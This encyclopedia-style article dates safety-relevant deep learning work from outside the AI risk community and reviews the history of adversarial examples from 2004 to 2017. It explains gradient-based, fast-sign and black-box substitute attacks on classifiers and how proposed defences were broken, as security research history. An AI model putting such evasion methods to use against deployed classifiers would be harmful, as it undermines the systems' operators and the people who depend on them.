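# Safety-relevant deep learning research outside the AI risk community before 2018

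## The AI risk community, deep learning and the delay in question

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, became the leading method in artificial intelligence in the years after 2012. From 2013 on, researchers at universities and technology companies published a good deal about how these networks fail, what they learn, when they are overconfident and whom they treat unfairly. Most of these researchers gave ordinary scientific or practical reasons for the work. A much smaller group of people had argued since about 2000 that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. This group, the AI risk community, has a reputation for coming to deep learning late, around 2016.

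The AI risk community's reputation for delay combines two separate questions: when anyone began safety-relevant research on deep networks, and when the community began to use that research. The answers may be years apart.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations on lists of numbers. For a colour photograph, the list holds the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice of function replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones alone. For a whole layer this gives

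$$h = \max(0,\; Wx + b),$$

where $x$ is the list of inputs, $W$ the table of weights and $b$ the list of constants. The outputs $h$ then serve as inputs to the next layer. The bend at zero matters: a stack of pure weighted sums collapses algebraically into a single weighted sum, and extra layers would add nothing.

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A network does this by ending in one score $z_k$ for each category $k$. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

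$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

People tend to read $p_k$ as the model's confidence in category $k$, but the formula does not guarantee that a network will be right nine times in ten when it outputs 0.9.

The weights start out random, so training needs a measure of how badly the network is doing. That measure is the loss function. For classifiers it is usually $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct category. If the network gives the correct category 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it gives it 0.01, the loss is about 4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most. The gradient is the list of slopes $\partial L / \partial w$, one for each weight $w$, and each slope tells how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope,

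$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

with a small number $\eta$, the learning rate, setting the size of the step. Then it repeats the process on more examples. An algorithm called backpropagation finds all the slopes in one backward sweep through the layers, which is what makes the method affordable for millions of weights.

Nobody chooses a network's individual weights, so a trained network comes with no explanation of what its parts do. Backpropagation, which computes the gradients used to train the weights, can also compute the gradient of an output with respect to each pixel of the input. A researcher can therefore keep the weights fixed and adjust the image. This method underlies much of the work on adversarial examples (inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a model misclassify them) and feature visualization (making an image that strongly activates a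 chosen part of a network, to show what that part responds to).

### The 2012 ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a large database of labelled photographs. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted pictures into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million examples. The usual score is the top-5 error, the share of test pictures for which the correct label is not among the program's five best guesses. The winners in 2010 and 2011 fed hand-designed image features into a fairly simple learned classifier, and scored 28.2% and 25.8%. Neither year had a deep learning entry, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019).

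*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a deep network, now called AlexNet, that the three University of Toronto researchers entered in the 2012 ImageNet competition. The network had 60 million adjustable numbers and eight layers of weights. Five of the layers were convolutional, meaning that they applied the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards, with about 90 passes through the data in batches of 128 pictures, or some 840,000 steps of gradient descent.

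AlexNet's top-5 error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The 15.3% comes from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had trained on extra pictures from a larger ImageNet release. The results table at ImageNet (2012) also lists an entry that used only the supplied data, with an error of 16.4%. A single network had an error of about 18.2%, which would still have won by eight percentage points.

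The organisers presented the results at a workshop in Florence on 12 October 2012, and ImageNet published them in full the next day. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues call 2012 a turning point in their history of the contest, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and report that the vast majority of the 2013 entries used deep convolutional networks. Before that, mainstream computer vision researchers had little interest in them. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall in a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks.

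This is why 2012 is the starting point for measuring the delay. Until October of that year, someone worried about advanced AI had little public evidence that deep learning would overtake rival methods. The date is still a convention, since backpropagation was already in wide use in the 1980s and some researchers were training deep networks well before the contest. One can also argue for a later start, because a program that names objects in photographs is weak evidence about machines that plan and act, and the striking results on Atari games and Go came afterwards. If anything, starting in 2012 overstates the delay.

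### Who made up the AI risk community

In 2012 the AI risk community consisted mainly of two institutes and the people who read and argued with them, many of them on the web forum LessWrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that as late as 2014 these two did almost all the work in the field and spent $1.75 million between them. The Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014 and gave out research grants from a $10 million gift by Elon Musk. In 2016 the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder, made AI risk a priority. AI Impacts counted more than 50 organisations with AI safety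 programmes by that year, and about $6.6 million in spending. The community's style of thinking still came from the earlier period. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes how this earlier work modelled an AI as a rational agent maximising expected value and asked what would go wrong if such an agent became very capable. FHI worked mostly on large strategic questions and MIRI on mathematics and logic, with little emphasis on deep learning. When Open Philanthropy surveyed the field in 2015, it found that very little of the attention to these risks came from researchers with substantial expertise in machine learning.

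### A test for outside work

To tell whether research came from outside this community one needs a rule, and the spending estimate by AI Impacts contains the beginnings of one. It covers people who saw themselves as working on AI safety and leaves out anyone who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons. That is a test of purpose. Purposes are hard to see, though, and people can keep them to themselves, so it helps to add two things that leave a paper trail. For any given piece of research, then:

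- Employer: did its authors work for an organisation in the AI risk community?
- Funder: did such an organisation, or a donor acting on its concerns, pay for the research?
- Stated purpose: did the authors give catastrophe from advanced AI as a reason for doing it?

Research counts as outside work only if the answer to all three questions is no. The rule is deliberately strict, because counting less research as outside work makes what remains safer evidence that there was a lot of it. The answers should reflect the researchers' situation when they did the work, since people change jobs and sometimes their views.

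Ian Goodfellow's career shows why the timing matters. He co-wrote the first papers on adversarial examples in deep networks while at the University of Montreal and then at Google, and those papers get three noes. In 2016 he moved to OpenAI, a laboratory with close ties to the AI risk community, and in 2017 he returned to Google. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), an agenda for safety research on machine learning, thanks him for helpful discussions, but it also thanks Google's Jeff Dean, who would not be considered a member of the community on that basis.

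The employer, funder and purpose criteria give different results for Jacob Steinhardt. In 2015 he was a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, so he does not meet the employer criterion. He clearly meets the purpose criterion. He was a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, had joined a 2013 meeting with MIRI about its strategy, and warned that humans might lose the ability to understand or intervene in complex autonomous systems. Whether he meets the funder criterion is less clear, because advising a funder is different from having it pay for one's research. Sorting authors by the university on the title page would misclassify both Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, whose affiliation on *Concrete Problems* is UC Berkeley, although the acknowledgements list a grant from the Future of Life Institute.

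Victoria Krakovna is a similar case. She co-founded the Future of Life Institute while a doctoral student at Harvard, although her thesis, on building interpretable models, sounds like mainstream statistics. Open Philanthropy quotes the institute's description of itself as "volunteer-run", so a search for salaries could easily miss her. In the Future of Life Institute's *Victoria Krakovna*, a question-and-answer profile, she recalls becoming convinced of the importance of AI safety during graduate school and explains that organising the institute's events pushed her thesis work towards machine learning.

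Chris Olah is the hardest of the individual cases, because the answer depends on the year. He worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and contributed to two well-known efforts to show what networks respond to, DeepDream in 2015 and *Feature Visualization* in 2017. Google employed him and funded the work, so neither his employer nor his funding ties these projects to the AI risk community. His purpose is harder to establish. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes him as someone who thinks a lot about the safety of highly general AI, but that essay was written after these projects and cannot show why he began them. The public record changes in June 2016, when Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, announced *Concrete Problems* on Google's research blog. Even there he called most of the older debate "very hypothetical and speculative". Judging by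 the reasons on record at the time, DeepDream therefore counts as outside work. *Feature Visualization* is a borderline case, and relying heavily on it weakens an argument.

Whole laboratories raise the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI launched in December 2015 with the support of Musk and Sam Altman, both of whom had publicly called advanced AI a threat to humanity's existence, and Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in March 2017, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. Taken literally, the funder question would assign nearly everything OpenAI produced to the AI risk community, even its research on playing video games. That is too broad a description of what its staff cared about, but it does little harm here, since OpenAI was new and most of the relevant research came from elsewhere. For universities, the question has to be who paid for the particular research. Open Philanthropy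 also gave $2.4 million to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, a large academic group, in July 2017, and it would be silly to reclassify every later paper from Montreal because of that grant.

Papers from DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, have to be classified one by one. One of its founders, Shane Legg, had earlier won a prize from the Singularity Institute, but Google funded the laboratory, and most of the staff did not work on safety. AI Impacts estimated that DeepMind's technical safety group had three to four full-time researchers at the end of 2016, most of them very recent arrivals. Some of DeepMind's safety work was done jointly with the AI risk community. For example, the Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* reports a paper by DeepMind's Laurent Orseau and FHI's Stuart Armstrong on agents that humans can safely interrupt. Such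 papers count as inside the community, while a DeepMind paper with no such co-author, grant or stated aim counts as outside it, regardless of what DeepMind's founders believed.

### Production delay and uptake delay

The production delay is the time from deep learning's 2012 breakthrough to the first safety-relevant research on deep networks by anyone. There is only one such figure, regardless of the membership test. It depends on what "safety-relevant" means, and most of the disagreement is about that.

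The uptake delay is the time from the publication of a piece of outside work to its first documented use by the AI risk community, such as a citation, a grant or an experiment that builds on the work. Each piece has its own uptake delay, so the community could have been quick to use one line of research and slow to use another. People read and discuss papers long before they cite them, so the true delay may be shorter than the recorded one.

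The membership test matters here because a use only counts if a member of the community made it. *Concrete Problems* is hard to classify. Amodei and colleagues list FHI and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community" and contrast their own empirical approach with it, which makes them sound like outsiders. Yet Amodei, like Steinhardt, advised Open Philanthropy, and Christiano had his grant. If the paper belongs to the AI risk community, its citations of earlier machine learning research are evidence of uptake by mid-2016. Otherwise, the date of uptake has to be established from other evidence.

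People who accept all these dates can still disagree about what to conclude from them. One view is that the outside work was safety research whatever its authors' motives, so the delay was short. Others hold that it addressed different problems from the ones that worried the AI risk community, so counting it does little to shorten the delay. A more critical view is that the outside work was safety research and the AI risk community neglected it.

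## Adversarial examples, 2013 to 2017

Research on adversarial examples began with junk email, eight years before a deep network won the ImageNet contest. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) is a history of the subject by two security researchers at the University of Cagliari. They date the first paper to 2004 and complain that newcomers keep dating the field to 2014, when deep learning researchers encountered the same problem. It is debatable how much the older work should count, since most of it targeted simple statistical filters. But several of its ideas reappear in the papers on deep networks, and the earlier researchers explained their reasons for the work clearly.

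### Spam filters and malware detectors, 2004 to 2013

A common kind of spam filter in the early 2000s, naive Bayes, gave every word a score for how much more often it occurs in spam than in ordinary mail. It added up the scores and blocked any message whose total passed a threshold. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, asked what a spammer who knew the scores would do. Suppose that change $i$ to a message costs the spammer $W_i$ and lowers the total by $\Delta_i$. The cheapest way past the filter solves

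$$\min \sum_i W_i\,\delta_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \Delta_i\,\delta_i \ge g,\qquad \delta_i \in \{0,1\},$$

where $g$ is the amount by which the message exceeds the threshold and $\delta_i$ is 1 if the spammer makes the change.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on the archive of a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages, and it missed all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 innocent words to each. Against the same attack, a second filter that predicted the spammer's best move and corrected for it missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. This result assumes that each side knows the other's costs and methods. When the two sides took turns adapting, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. The work was motivated by a practical problem: spam filters and fraud detectors get worse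 after deployment because people adapt to them, and rebuilding them by hand is expensive.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought it unrealistic to assume that a spammer has a full copy of the filter. Their attacker has only a test account behind the filter and can see which messages arrive. The attack starts from a legitimate message and changes it step by step towards the spam, keeping each version that still gets through. An attacker with a dictionary of 23,000 words needed a median of 23 word changes to beat naive Bayes and 10 to beat another linear method, with both filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attacks used a median of 261,000 and 119,000 test messages respectively, which a mail provider might well notice. Restricting the attacker to 1,000 common words reduced these medians to 25,000 and 10,000, and required only a few more changes per message. Lowd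 and Meek acknowledged that solving a spammer's problems might look counterproductive, but argued that finding classifiers' weaknesses is the only way to fix them.

Both attacks work on linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs. Some researchers hoped nonlinear classifiers would be safer. Biggio and Roli recount that Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, attacked it as hard as they could, and got only 0.025% of the malicious files past it. Šrndić and Laskov guessed that the detector's complicated nonlinear transformation was protecting it.

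The guess was wrong, and both men helped to show it. With Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), they used the gradient to attack nonlinear classifiers. (The year is that of a copy posted online; the paper came out at a conference in 2013.) Let $g(x)$ be the classifier's score for "malicious". The attacker starts from a malicious file $x^0$ and looks for

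$$x^* = \arg\min_x\, g(x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max},$$

taking small steps down the gradient of $g$ and returning to the edge of the permitted region whenever a step goes outside it. The inputs were counts of about 100 keywords in a PDF. Because deleting parts of a PDF tends to break it, the attacker could only add keywords. Between 5 and 10 additions were nearly always enough to beat a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, and a nonlinear version held out somewhat longer. An attacker who could not see the classifier did almost as well by training a copy on 100 files, with labels from the real one, and attacking the copy.

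Neural networks at first seemed much harder to attack. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions in the network's output, where the gradient is close to zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. When they added a term that pulled the file towards known legitimate ones, the attack worked on the networks too. A classifier can therefore resist a gradient attack simply because its gradients are uninformative, which misled defenders of deep networks a few years later. Biggio and colleagues also list adding the attack samples to the training set as a possible remedy. Their networks had a single hidden layer, though, so calling this deep learning research is a stretch. The stated motive was security, and the regional government of Sardinia provided part of the funding.

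### The discovery in deep networks

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) was the first paper on adversarial examples in deep networks, and it gave them their name. It appeared in December 2013, fourteen months after the ImageNet result. Most of the researchers worked at Google or New York University, and one, Ilya Sutskever, had helped build AlexNet, one of the networks they attacked.

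They started with a correctly classified image $x$, chose a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce it:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r) = l,\quad x + r \in [0,1]^m .$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $m$ is the number of pixel values, and $\|r\|_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images. The last condition keeps every pixel within the legal range of brightness. Solving this exactly is hard for a neural network, so they minimised

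$$c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}_f(x+r,\, l)$$

instead, with a standard optimisation algorithm called L-BFGS. The first term keeps the change small and the second pushes the network towards the wrong label. They then searched for a value of $c$ at which the altered image takes the label $l$.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reported adversarial examples for every image tested, in all the networks studied. AlexNet labeled every altered image in one set an ostrich, though each looked identical to an original it had classified correctly. Random noise was far less effective. On MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits hard to read left about half of them correctly classified. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

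Szegedy and colleagues found it more surprising that the same altered images also caused errors in other networks. To test this, they split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Images altered against one network caused an error rate of 26.2% in a network of a different shape trained on the same half, and 5.9% in a network of the same shape trained on the other half. The 5.9% figure is modest, since noise of similar strength gives 2.4%, though people often cite the result as showing that adversarial examples transfer freely. The effect was much clearer when they magnified the alterations by about two-thirds, to a standard deviation of 0.1. The error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while equally strong noise still caused less than 3%, so the alterations exploit something that is not just an accident of one training run.

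Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggest that adversarial examples might be scattered through the space of images as the rational numbers are among the reals, so rare that no test set contains one and yet close to every image. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. If the product of these limits were small, no tiny change to an image could alter the output much. The limits for AlexNet's eight layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is nearly 800,000, which is too large to guarantee that the network is stable. The researchers point out that a large limit does not prove that a network is unstable either.

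Szegedy and colleagues do not give security as a reason for their work in "Intriguing properties of neural networks". The paper is about the "counter-intuitive properties" of networks, and its first half covers a property other than adversarial examples, the meaning of individual units. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues wanted to learn which features of an object a network relies on to recognize it, and expected that turning one object into another would require visible changes to its shape or background. Biggio's group had set out to evade a detector. The two groups arrived at nearly the same method in the same year.

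### The linearity argument

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), all at Google, proposed a simpler explanation. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas most people had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. They also proposed an attack that required much less computation.

Take a plain weighted sum with weights $w$ and inputs $x$, and add a small change $\eta$ to the inputs. The score becomes

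$$w\cdot(x+\eta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\eta .$$

Suppose no single input may move by more than $\varepsilon$. The most damaging choice is to push every input by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score: up where the weight is positive, down where it is negative. In symbols, $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Each input then adds $\varepsilon$ times the size of its weight. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the total shift is

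$$w\cdot\eta = \varepsilon\, m\, n .$$

The limit on each input stays the same however many inputs there are, but the shift in the score grows with their number. With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the score moves by $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 1000 = 1.0$, though no input has moved by more than 0.01. If the correct answer was ahead by 0.5, it is now behind by 0.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move the score by only about 0.03. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has some 150,000 inputs, so there is far more room for small changes to add up. (Weights tend to be smaller when there are more inputs, so the shift will not usually grow in full proportion.)

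A deep network is not a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that engineers deliberately build networks to behave in fairly linear ways, since that makes them easier to train. Near a given image, then, one can treat the loss as a straight slope and apply the same trick to it. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

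Here $J$ is the training loss, $\theta$ the network's weights and $y$ the correct label. The attacker runs the image through the network, uses backpropagation to find the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel, keeps only the sign of each derivative, and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. This takes one backward pass, whereas the earlier method had to solve an optimisation problem for each image.

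The paper's best-known picture shows a panda, which GoogLeNet, a strong ImageNet network of the time, labelled correctly with 57.7% confidence and, after a change too small to see, labelled a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. On MNIST, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1, a maxout neural network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but people can still read the digits. On ImageNet, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports error rates of about 63 to 69% for steps between 2 and 32 brightness levels. A sixteen times larger step probably makes so little difference because the slope at the original image is a poor guide to what happens further away, a weakness of any single-step attack.

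Goodfellow and colleagues also used the linear view to explain transfer. If the direction of a change is what matters, adversarial examples fill broad regions, and networks that learn similar weights for the same task will share many of them. They tested this by giving images altered against the maxout network to a simple linear classifier. When both made a mistake, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a classifier built from units that respond only near particular points in the input space, the figure was 54.3%. Averaging twelve networks did not help much, as the group still got 91.1% of the altered images wrong when the attack was aimed at all of them.

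*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted", but the explanation has held up less well than the attack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where a network's output bends along the line from an image to its adversarial version. Under the linear explanation, the two should lie in the same straight stretch. They did not, and there were more bends in the adversarial direction than in random ones. A path with many slight bends can still rise almost steadily, so this result may not weaken the explanation as much as the 2019 paper claims. But the original argument proves only that linearity is enough to produce adversarial examples, and there is weaker evidence that linearity is what produces them in deep networks.

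### Adversarial training

A cheap attack made it practical to use adversarial examples during training. Szegedy and colleagues had tried this on a small scale, but generating the examples was too slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the usual loss with an average of two:

$$\tilde J = \alpha\,J(\theta,x,y) + (1-\alpha)\,J\big(\theta,\; x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)),\; y\big),$$

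with $\alpha = 0.5$. The network learns from each image and from an altered copy, and because the copies depend on the current weights, they keep changing as the network learns.

Adversarial training cut the error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same size left it at 86 to 90%. With a larger network, adversarial training also cut the error on ordinary digits to an average of 0.78%, compared with 1.14% for the same network without it. This was a large part of the technique's appeal at the time, because it made the technique useful even to people who did not expect an attack.

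The 17.9% error rate is limited evidence of robustness for two reasons. When the improved network misclassified an adversarial digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%. More importantly, the test used the same one-step attack as the training, so it did not measure how the network would perform against a better attack.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* is clearer about its motive than its predecessor. Its closing discussion argues that correct answers on test data do not show that models "truly understand the tasks we have asked them to perform". Goodfellow and colleagues wanted training methods that would produce more stable behaviour, and, as in the earlier paper, security was not the motive. They suspected a trade-off, because the linearity that makes networks easy to train also makes them easy to mislead.

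### Confident labels for meaningless images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images from scratch instead of slightly altering real ones. They found that networks gave confident labels to pictures that people could not recognise as anything. Strictly speaking, these pictures are not adversarial examples, but the two papers appeared in the same month and researchers have discussed them together ever since.

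The method imitates natural selection. A program keeps the highest-scoring image so far for each category, randomly changes one of them, and runs the result through the network. If the new image scores higher in any category than the image kept for that category, it replaces the old one. Nguyen and colleagues generated images in two ways. One treats each pixel separately and produces something like television static. The other uses a small mathematical function to generate the whole image, which produces symmetric, repeating patterns.

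On MNIST, both methods soon produced images that the network classified as particular digits with 99.99% confidence. ImageNet was harder. The static-like images had a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although 45 of the 1,000 categories had an image with at least 99%. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Many contained a fragment of the right object, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, which seems to have been nearly enough to produce the classification.

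Retraining gave mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues put the evolved images into a new category, retrained the network, and evolved more images. With MNIST they did this fifteen times, and the new images still reached 99.99% confidence. With ImageNet a single round lowered median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network may mostly have learned to spot images made by this particular program, since it also assigned the new category to 64% of a set of recognisable pictures that people had bred with the same kind of program.

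Goodfellow and colleagues replied in an appendix that fooling a network did not require evolution. They fed 10,000 samples of random noise to an MNIST network, and it assigned more than 50% probability to some digit in 98.35% of cases. They conceded that producing an image for one chosen category is harder.

Nguyen and colleagues found the flaw unintentionally. They write that they "had hoped the resultant images would be recognizable", and they were interested in how computer vision differs from human vision and in what evolution can create. They entered some of the images in a competition at the University of Wyoming Art Museum, which accepted and displayed them. Towards the end of the paper, they discuss the risks that someone might use such an image to get past a face-recognition camera and that driverless cars were starting to depend on these networks.

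### Attacks without access to the weights

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) described an attack on deep networks that required neither the network's weights nor a large set of similar training data. Every earlier attack had needed one or the other. The attacker only has to send inputs to the model and see the labels it returns, so a company can't prevent the attack just by keeping its model on its own servers.

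The attack builds an imitation of the target:

1. Collect a few starting inputs, for instance ten images of each digit, and ask the target to label them.
2. Train a substitute network on those labels.
3. For each input, use the substitute's gradients to find the direction in which its answer changes fastest, and create a new input a small step that way.
4. Send the new inputs to the target for labels, add them to the collection and train the substitute again.
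5. After several rounds, make adversarial examples against the substitute and send those to the target.

Step 3 keeps the number of queries manageable. Random inputs turned out to be useless for training a substitute, but inputs near a change of label reveal the target's decision boundaries. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds.

Papernot and colleagues tried the attack on models they had trained by uploading data to three commercial services. MetaMind's deep network misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples, Amazon's model 96.19% and Google's 88.94%. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) notes that the Google service was not the ready-made vision system that Google had trained on its own data, so these results do not show that the companies' flagship products were equally vulnerable. The test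 was still fairer than attacking a network one has built oneself, because the services did the training and kept the details hidden.

The attack by Papernot and colleagues resembled earlier work in security research. Lowd and Meek had learned about a filter from its answers alone, and Biggio's group had attacked a copy of the target trained on the target's labels. Papernot and colleagues added a way to do this against deep networks without first collecting a large dataset. Biggio and Roli also object to the claim that such an attacker knows nothing, since anyone attacking an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels and can guess what the training pictures looked like.

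"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" is motivated by security throughout. Its examples include altered traffic signs that could cause a car without safeguards to behave dangerously, and the researchers told the three companies whose models they had attacked about the attack. Three of the six authors were at Pennsylvania State University, one at the University of Wisconsin and one at the US Army Research Laboratory. The sixth, Goodfellow, is listed under OpenAI, but according to a footnote he did the work at Google, so his new affiliation is no reason to count the paper as work from the AI risk community.

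### Defences proposed and broken

By late 2017, Biggio and Roli could count more than 150 papers on the subject from the previous two years, many of them proposing defences. The best-known early defence, defensive distillation, came from Papernot and several of the same collaborators in 2015. It modifies the softmax function by dividing the scores by a number $T$, called the temperature:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

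A high temperature $T$ makes a network's output probabilities more even. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, then trains a second at the same temperature to reproduce the first one's probabilities. The second network is then used with $T = 1$. In the original tests, this defense cut the success rate of attacks from about 95% to 0.5%.

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, showed in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that defensive distillation provided no real protection. A network trained at a high temperature learns very large scores to offset the division by the temperature. When the temperature is set back to 1, those scores push the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient almost vanishes. Existing attacks failed because they relied on that gradient, a problem similar to the flat regions that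 Biggio's group had encountered in 2013.

Carlini and Wagner avoided the problem by working with the scores before softmax. To make the network choose label $t$, they looked for a change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the score for $t$ rises relative to the highest of the other scores, and $\kappa$ sets how big a lead the attacker wants. They made versions for three measures of the size of a change, and all three succeeded on 100% of the images they tried, with or without distillation. Papernot and colleagues' own substitute attack also defeated distillation, because the attacker takes gradients from the substitute instead of the target.

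Some researchers thought that if networks could not resist adversarial examples, they might at least detect them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten proposed detection methods and defeated all of them. Some of the methods trained a second network to tell altered images from normal ones, some looked for unusual statistics in the pixels or in the network's internal activity, and one ran the network repeatedly with parts of it randomly switched off to see whether the answers agreed. Carlini and Wagner usually defeated a method by adding its detector to the attack's objective, so that the altered image had to fool both the classifier and the detector. The method that randomly switched off parts of the network held up best, because defeating it required larger changes to the images.

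Carlini and Wagner also found that some of the detectors worked only on MNIST, and that several authors had tested against weak attacks or against attackers who did not know the detector was there. Security researchers had been warning about this for years. Biggio and Roli draw the same lesson from the PDF detector, that surviving an attack designed for a different system is weak evidence of how a classifier will do against one designed for it. Carlini and Wagner were also motivated by security, and wanted to know whether networks could be trusted in settings such as self-driving cars, where someone might want them to fail.

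### Training against the worst case

Aleksander Madry and four colleagues at MIT tried to get out of this cycle by first stating what a defence should achieve. Their paper, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), sets this objective:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

$S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, here those that alter each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. The inner maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause on one image. The expectation averages this loss over images and their labels, and the outer minimization finds the weights $\theta$ that make the average as low as possible. Ordinary training is the special case in which $S$ allows no change to the image.

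The form was not new. Biggio and colleagues mention in their 2013 paper that others had already used a min-max approach to classifier security, and Goodfellow and colleagues had described adversarial training as minimising the worst-case error. The difference lay in how seriously Madry's group took the inner problem. The fast gradient sign method solves it with one step. They took many smaller ones:

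$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + a\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $a$ is the size of each step and $\Pi$ brings the image back inside the permitted range if it has strayed out. This is projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, and it is close to what Biggio's group had done with PDF files. At each stage of training, the network learns from the images that PGD finds.

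For MNIST they allowed changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, the limit was 8 brightness levels out of 255. The table gives the share of test images the trained networks classified correctly.

| | Unaltered images | Fast gradient sign | Strongest PGD attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.8% | 95.6% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

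For comparison, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network of the same design classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly, but only 3.5% under PGD. The new training therefore made the network much more resistant to attack, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about eight points, and the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. Madry's group also trained a CIFAR-10 network on one-step examples, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done with digits. It classified 95.1% of one-step examples correctly and none of the PGD examples, which supports the doubt about the 17.9% figure from 2014.

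A stronger attack might still exist, because PGD climbs to a nearby peak of the loss and there might be a higher one elsewhere. But when Madry's group restarted the attack from many random points around the same image, they found that nearly all the peaks were of similar height. This makes it plausible that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though the result was observed on particular networks and is not guaranteed. It also doesn't cover changes outside $S$, such as rotating the image or changing a few pixels by a large amount.

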